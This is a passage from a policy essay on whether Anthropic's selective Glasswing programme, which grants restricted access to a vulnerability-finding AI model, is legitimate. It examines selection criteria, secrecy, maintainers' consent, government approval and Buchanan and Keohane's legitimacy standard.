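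The complaint is sharpest from places that had no influence over either company or the US government. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a conference in Addis Ababa, describes Africa's exclusion from Glasswing as "a sovereign decision made by a private United States company" that no African government could change. Huawei built an estimated 70% of Africa's 4G networks, but Anthropic's terms bar Huawei from its models, so Huawei could not use Mythos to check that equipment. Gorsky's claim that no African organisation was a member is hard to confirm because Anthropic did not publish the full list of members.

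Mosk likewise compares Glasswing to an export control, since a private restriction divided a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. Anthropic had adopted the geopolitical part of the restriction before Glasswing, when it extended its ban in September 2025 to companies with majority owners in China and other unsupported regions. The programme's results therefore played no part in that decision.

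Recent legal writing on private AI power reaches a similar view. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, which concerns what people accept. Social media made it far easier to speak and organise, but the public still came to question why a few firms should make the rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded by setting up an Oversight Board that works somewhat like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can improve how a company decides but don't explain why the company should have the power at all. His earlier *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about the principles that Anthropic writes for its models, arguing that "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority".

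The property reply also gives no protection against the state. Governments regulate the sale of explosives, medicines and weapons, however responsible the seller. If Glasswing is only a sale, the Commerce Department's June order was an ordinary, if drastic, restriction on a dangerous product. Premise 5 was supposed to give a government a reason to leave Anthropic's choices alone, and ownership alone does not give it one.

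### Refusing a customer and deciding who is defended first

Anthropic has a strong claim to refuse particular customers and uses, as in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic said it had accepted most of the government's demands and was holding out over two exceptions. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets it direct private production. Anthropic's case rested on not wanting to take part in certain uses, and it would have been just as strong if Claude had never found a software flaw.

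A right to decide who is defended first is much broader than a right to refuse. It would mean that others ought to accept Anthropic's order of priority, and that a government would wrong the company by changing it. The right to refuse implies neither. In 2021, vaccine makers could decline to sell to a particular buyer, but governments decided whether nurses or teachers in their countries got the first doses. The companies had far more influence over which countries got doses early, and poorer countries objected for much the same reason as Gorsky.

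A law could respect the first right and deny the second. Congress could require any developer with a restricted cyber model to reserve a third of its places for hospitals and public utilities, while letting it reject any applicant that failed its security checks. Anthropic could then turn away a hospital it did not trust with the model, but it could not give the reserved places to banks and cloud companies, however many flaws they would have found.

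## Whether results count without published criteria or consent

A law that reserved places for hospitals and utilities would make the order of priority public and would be passed by elected representatives. Neither is true of the way Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen recipients. A company can't hold elections, but it can publish its rules and ask the people affected what they think. Whether it does so bears on premise 5 and on whether anyone can check the other four.

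### What the developers have published about selection

Anthropic has published more about who can apply than about how it chooses. In April it described its recipients as organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added that new members had to meet its security requirements and that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Since October it has published the three tiers, an application form, the evidence it wants from Red Team applicants and a general list of considerations that can lead to refusal.

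A refused applicant would still know little about how Anthropic chooses. The 100 million figure is an estimate about most of the organisations Anthropic had already picked, not a threshold, so a hospital network with 10 million patients can't tell from it whether it is too small. Anthropic has not published a ranking rule, so outsiders can't tell whether a bank or a water utility goes first when both are secure enough. It also hasn't published its reasons for particular refusals or a way to appeal. Rejected applicants can apply to Anthropic again after seven days, which is the closest thing to an appeal.

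OpenAI has a similar gap. It says it prefers objective criteria, and the identity checks for its lower tier come close to meeting them, but it largely uses its own judgement to decide who gets its specialised models.

Anthropic gives more guidance on who can use OSS Scanner, the free scanning service for open-source projects that it launched in October, than on who can get the model itself. The organisations that want the model have much more at stake. For OSS Scanner, maintainers apply through a public code repository. Anthropic looks at how exposed a project is to remote attacks, how many users and other projects depend on it, its age, how often it changes, its licence, and a public "criticality score" that the Open Source Security Foundation devised. It usually excludes new projects and copies of existing ones. Anthropic makes what it calls a holistic decision and doesn't say how much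 each factor counts, but a maintainer could read the list and make a good guess at whether their project would be accepted.

### Why a result needs a stated aim

Nobody can judge whether a result is a success without knowing the programme's purpose, and Anthropic has described Glasswing's purpose in several ways. In May it wrote that Glasswing gives the most systemically important defenders an advantage over attackers. In June it gave its long-term goals as making all software more secure and helping the industry adjust to AI. In August it stressed the time that defenders had gained before similar models spread.

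The same results can meet one of these aims but not another. If the partners fixed thousands of flaws in their own products while small vendors' software stayed as weak as before, Glasswing would have given important defenders an advantage but done little for "all software". If the partners fixed most of the flaws only after rival models had arrived, they would have gained little from the head start, however many they fixed in total.

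Anthropic also chooses the measures after seeing the data. Suppose a programme has no real effect, and each of five possible measures has an even chance of looking good by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Real measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a developer that can pick which measure to report afterwards will usually find a flattering one. Medical researchers guard against this by registering a trial's main outcome before the trial starts.

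In May, Anthropic's headline number was the 10,000 serious flaws that partners had found. In October it was 129,000 verified flaws of any severity, though Anthropic also gave a figure for the serious ones. Both are counts of flaws found, but in June Anthropic had said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed. The natural measure for that aim is the number of flaws partners have fixed, which Anthropic has not published.

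There is no sign that Anthropic has falsified anything. In its November update, it reported three lower totals than in October because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. A company that cared only about looking good would probably not have done that. But only Anthropic holds the data, so only it could have found the error, and readers depend on its willingness to look. For the next group of recipients, it could name in advance one main measure for each kind of organisation, such as the number of fixes released within 90 days.

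### What secrecy protects

Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details secret. In May it explained that fully describing its partners' findings would put users at risk, and said it would say much more once the patches were widely installed.

That reason applies to some kinds of information much more than others.

| Information | Would it help attackers? | What Anthropic could publish |
|---|---|---|
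| Details of unpatched flaws | Yes | A hash now and the details later, as it does for open-source flaws |
| Names of recipients | Somewhat, because they may become targets | Numbers by sector and country |
| Checks that catch impostors | Yes, because attackers could prepare for them | The standard that applicants must meet |
| Order of priority among honest applicants | Hardly | The rule itself |
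| Number of refusals and the main reasons | Hardly | The numbers |
| Partners' totals for fixed flaws | Hardly | The totals, once an auditor has checked them |

Anthropic publicly named its 11 launch partners, so it evidently did not think naming recipients was always too dangerous. An auditor could handle most of the harder cases by reviewing the partners' records in confidence, checking that no two partners had counted the same flaw in a shared component, and publishing only the corrected totals.

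Governments already publish rules for decisions that spies would like to influence. The United States publishes its security clearance guidelines and normally gives rejected applicants written reasons and a chance to appeal. A foreign agent can read the guidelines but still has to pass the background investigation.

Anthropic could commit to a ranking rule without revealing it at first. It would publish a hash of the rule before choosing recipients and the text afterwards, as it does with flaws. Readers could then confirm that it had not rewritten the rule to suit the results. It would have to add random characters to the text before hashing it, or outsiders could guess likely rules and test them against the hash. This would not help applicants at the time, but it would make the results easier to believe.

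### Whose consent would matter

The recipients consented by applying or accepting an invitation. But people usually agree to decisions that benefit them, so the recipients' consent is weak evidence that the decision was fair to anyone else.

The excluded organisations have the strongest complaint. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, pointed out in May that a few vendors could now find flaws at the scale AI allows, while independent researchers, mid-sized vendors and downstream open-source maintainers could not. It also noted that others had asked whether this selective access might break antitrust law. Competition law doesn't require outsiders' consent, but it gives them some protection by limiting agreements between large companies when those agreements harm others.

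Anthropic could not reasonably need the consent of every organisation it refuses, because that would give a veto even to those it refused for good reason, such as an applicant that looked like a front for criminals. Excluded organisations can more fairly ask for a rule they might accept before knowing whether it favours them, and for someone to hear their objections. A small utility might well agree that makers of operating systems should go first, but it needs to see the rule to decide.

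The billions of people who use the software are part of the public, which can consent only through governments, if at all. Open-source maintainers are a much smaller group, and Anthropic has to deal with them directly because they turn its findings into patches.

### What maintainers have agreed to

Anthropic doesn't need permission to look for flaws in open-source software, since open-source licences let anyone study the code. But each report makes work for a maintainer, often a volunteer, who has to check it and write a fix before Anthropic publishes the details.

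By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. But Anthropic had also sent 1,129 reports without a further check, which it said it sometimes does when maintainers ask. Those made up 71% of all its reports at that point, and Mythos Preview had rated only 175 of them high or critical. So Anthropic was already letting some maintainers choose how many reports they received, though those who wanted fewer could only ask it to slow down.

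OSS Scanner made the faster route a formal choice. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), core maintainers enrol their project and can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what sort of patches would help. They can pause the reports or leave. Unvalidated findings carry no mandatory 90-day deadline, although one may begin if Anthropic later validates the flaw.

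Before the launch, penetration testers checked 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version, across 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better.

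The experience of curl was more mixed. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts that a fellow maintainer enrolled the project at the end of October, and that on 5 November Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered them into curl's public list over several days to soften the impact on the team. Their verdicts on the 45 were:

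- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were "just bugs"
- three were not bugs at all
- one was completely wrong, and Anthropic's suggested change would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

This replaces VulnCheck's interim count, which had six confirmed vulnerabilities among 25 verdicts. The final rate of 11% is far below the testers' results, but the two aren't directly comparable because the testers looked only at findings of high or critical severity, while the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low. Curl has also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem in the code, so the scanner mostly found real bugs but overstated their importance.

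Curl's maintainers assessed nine reports for each vulnerability they confirmed. On 18 November they still had to fix 11 of the bugs, most of which no user had run into. VulnCheck objects that the scanner shifts the work of validation onto maintainers. It does, but curl had asked for the reports. Stenberg accepts this, and adds that someone else with a capable model would probably have found the same problems. The objection is therefore weaker for enrolled projects than for those that received repeated reports of the same bug without asking for them.

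Curl can also withdraw its consent, and Stenberg thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. The ability to withdraw gives Anthropic a reason to improve the reports, and is a better safeguard than anything the excluded organisations have.

Maintainers' choices are limited, however. A project that leaves the scanner still gets reports through Anthropic's ordinary disclosure process. Anthropic also says the scanner is not meant for projects that are already overwhelmed, so the option helps them least.

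Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also sets new deadlines for reports from 1 January 2027, replacing the 90-day limit. The company will aim to publish details of high and critical flaws 30 days after reporting them and of other flaws after 45 days, or once there is a patch if that comes sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator.

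Shorter deadlines may be sensible now that attackers also have AI models that find flaws quickly. But at least 74% of the reports Anthropic had sent by May had no fix that it knew of after more than 90 days, so many maintainers will probably miss a 30-day limit. Anthropic says in the same policy that it tries to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project many reports, and that it generally accepts the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity. Maintainers therefore have some say over how many reports arrive and which deadline applies, but Anthropic decided how long each deadline is.

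Open-source maintainers seem to have had even less influence over who receives the model, although recipients that scan their code can add to their work. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with maintainers before the June expansion, but it did not name them or say whether they had changed the list.

### Whether government approval can stand in for public consent

Anthropic could argue that the public has consented indirectly, because Americans elect the government that worked with Anthropic on the June expansion and now reviews newcomers to the Specialized tier. This argument holds only if the legislature gave the officials authority to do this and the public can find out what they approved and why.

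Both published criteria and consent are in doubt. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June executive order as continuing to govern by broad executive discretion, which bypasses ordinary rulemaking. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and can be sued over the final rule. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a framework for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualifies.

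The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear by mid-October which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A citizen who wanted to hold the president responsible for an allocation would not know what standard officials had applied.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is an example of such approval. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of trusted partners and shared their participation with officials. Sam Altman called the restriction bad news. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. It is not clear whether officials could have removed a partner, or how other organisations could have applied to become one.

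Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which the government secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic one. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without public rules. Conner also wrote the Lawfare piece, so this article, from a think tank on the political left, is not independent support for it. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, also described the system as involuntary licensing in June.

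Conner doesn't object to the power itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and a way for legislators to overrule the decision. That seems a reasonable answer to the argument for secrecy. Publishing the benchmark's questions could let developers train their models to the test, but judges and congressional committees can examine classified material without publishing it.

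Unpublished approval still counts to some extent. But voters can't punish the president for a name that officials quietly approved or rejected, the way they can for the export order of 12 June, which they know about because it took away a product that people were using.

Officials may also have approved less than Anthropic needs to justify its choices. They could have checked the 150 organisations for security risks in June and found none, without considering whether a hospital should have come before a bank. If so, the government let Anthropic go ahead, but no democratic body chose the order of priority. The government could also give approval only on behalf of Americans, although the new members were in more than 15 countries and people in every country use the software.

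### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

No world electorate exists, so requiring full democratic consent for a decision that affects people everywhere would rule out almost anyone from making it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane address this problem for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. They look for a standard that is stricter than "it does some good" but doesn't require an institution to be democratic or perfectly just.

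Buchanan and Keohane argue that if an institution has the right to rule, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like each rule. This is very close to premise 5's claim about developers. Buchanan and Keohane also think the case for global institutions rests mainly on the benefits those institutions bring, so their theory should be fairly favorable to an argument from results.

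An institution first has to have the ongoing consent of democratic states. It should then meet three substantive criteria:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* It does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least disputed human rights.
- *Comparative benefit.* It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would provide significantly more without excessive costs of changing over.
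- *Institutional integrity.* There is no pattern of egregious disparity between what it does and its own stated procedures or goals.

Finally, it must give outsiders enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these criteria, and let them challenge its goals and the terms of its accountability.

Glasswing almost certainly passes the first of the three criteria, because refusing a hospital access to a model is not in itself a human rights violation. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Anthropic's ability to protect the hospital therefore does not prove that it has a duty to do so.

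Comparative benefit is harder to judge, but it is easier to meet than premise 4. That premise requires that no feasible chooser would have done as well, while Buchanan and Keohane ask only that no alternative be significantly better. Glasswing probably met their test in April, because no other body was ready to do the work. Anthropic has not made possible the comparisons needed to tell whether it still does.

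Anthropic's record on integrity is mixed. Its disclosure policy states that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding it reports, yet 63% of the reports on its November dashboard went out without an outside check. Maintainers had asked for some of those reports, so the disparity is hardly egregious. In October, Anthropic admitted that the programme had not reduced cyber risk enough, which counts in its favour because reducing that risk was the programme's main goal.

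The biggest problem is that outsiders often lack the information to tell whether an institution is effective. They can tell, however, whether it withholds that information. If it persistently does so, Buchanan and Keohane write, "that by itself creates a presumption that it is illegitimate". They compare such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which the buyer may then reasonably assume is bad.

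Anthropic's open-source scanning does fairly well by this test. Anthropic publishes definitions, totals and a ledger, which made it possible for VulnCheck and others to criticise the scanning. Its allocation of the models does badly, because outsiders lack the full list of recipients, the number of refusals, the ranking rule and the partners' patch counts. Anthropic could rebut the presumption by publishing some of this or letting an auditor see it. Buchanan and Keohane think the people who check an institution should not share its interests too closely, so an auditor that got most of its income from Anthropic would not be enough.

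They allow that an institution may fail one or two of the three criteria and still be legitimate if the alternative is grim, nothing better is feasible, and it has the means and the will to correct the fault. This exception fits Anthropic's position in April quite well. It is a weaker justification for leaving the same gaps open eight months later, after the company had built an application system and tripled the number of tiers from its first list.

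### How far the standard applies to a company

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their consent requirement for institutions that states create and can leave. No democratic state set up Glasswing, and the US government's cooperation does not amount to ongoing consent from multiple democratic states. Glasswing would therefore fail the requirement as written. But dropping it entirely would exempt a company from a condition that the World Trade Organization has to meet. It seems better to keep the requirement for decisions with large public stakes, such as the order in which critical infrastructure gets access, and drop it for routine checks on applicants.

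Karlsson Schaffer (2010) disputes even the original standard. In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, he argues that Buchanan and Keohane never establish why the consent of democratic states is necessary. He also says they treat institutions as tools for mutual benefit and inequalities of power as anomalies, although powerful states often shape institutions to suit themselves. His main objection is that they repeatedly mistake political disagreements for a lack of information, and so propose better information as the solution.

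The last point is a useful warning about Glasswing. Publishing every number would not settle whether banks or hospitals should get access first, and large companies would still have more influence over that decision.

But Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to contest and revise an institution's goals, as well as have information about it. More information may not end a disagreement, but people need some information to disagree at all. The used-car argument still holds despite the criticism, because a buyer who can't inspect the car has reason to be suspicious whatever the two sides think a fair price would be.

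Karlsson Schaffer would treat the criteria as values that any institution should try to live up to but that can conflict. He would also ask to whom an authority has to justify itself. Anthropic has mostly justified Glasswing to its partners, the US government and the security industry, and has given much less justification to the organisations it turned down.

### Whether any private company could have the legitimacy

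A broader objection is that no company could legitimately make these choices, whatever criteria it published. Even a simple rule, such as giving new models first to credible defenders, raises political questions. An American company may think first of the firms that protect American consumers, while people in a smaller country may think first of their own government's cybersecurity agency. If two rival governments claim the same country, someone has to decide which is the defender. An ally may also become less democratic after its agencies have received the model.

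These are good reasons not to let a company decide which governments get such a model. They matter much less when a reviewer is checking whether a hospital's logins are secure or whether a penetration tester has the certificates it claims. Most applications since October are probably closer to these checks than to decisions about governments.

The objection also applies to national governments when their decisions affect people abroad. A White House official has no more of a mandate from a hospital in Kenya than an Anthropic employee does, and no international body is ready to take over these decisions.

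Being private does not always disqualify an organization from making such choices either. For decades a private nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing, ran the American system that allocates donated organs. People died waiting, so its choices mattered at least as much as Anthropic's. But Congress created the system by law, and the nonprofit worked under a federal contract. The rules that ranked patients were public and open to comment, so the patients and doctors who still argued about them knew what the rules were.

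A similar arrangement could let Anthropic keep screening applicants while a public body set the order of priority. The company's results would then be evidence for or against renewing its contract. Congress made that kind of judgement about the organ transplant system in 2023, when it passed a law opening the work to other contractors after years of complaints about the system's performance.
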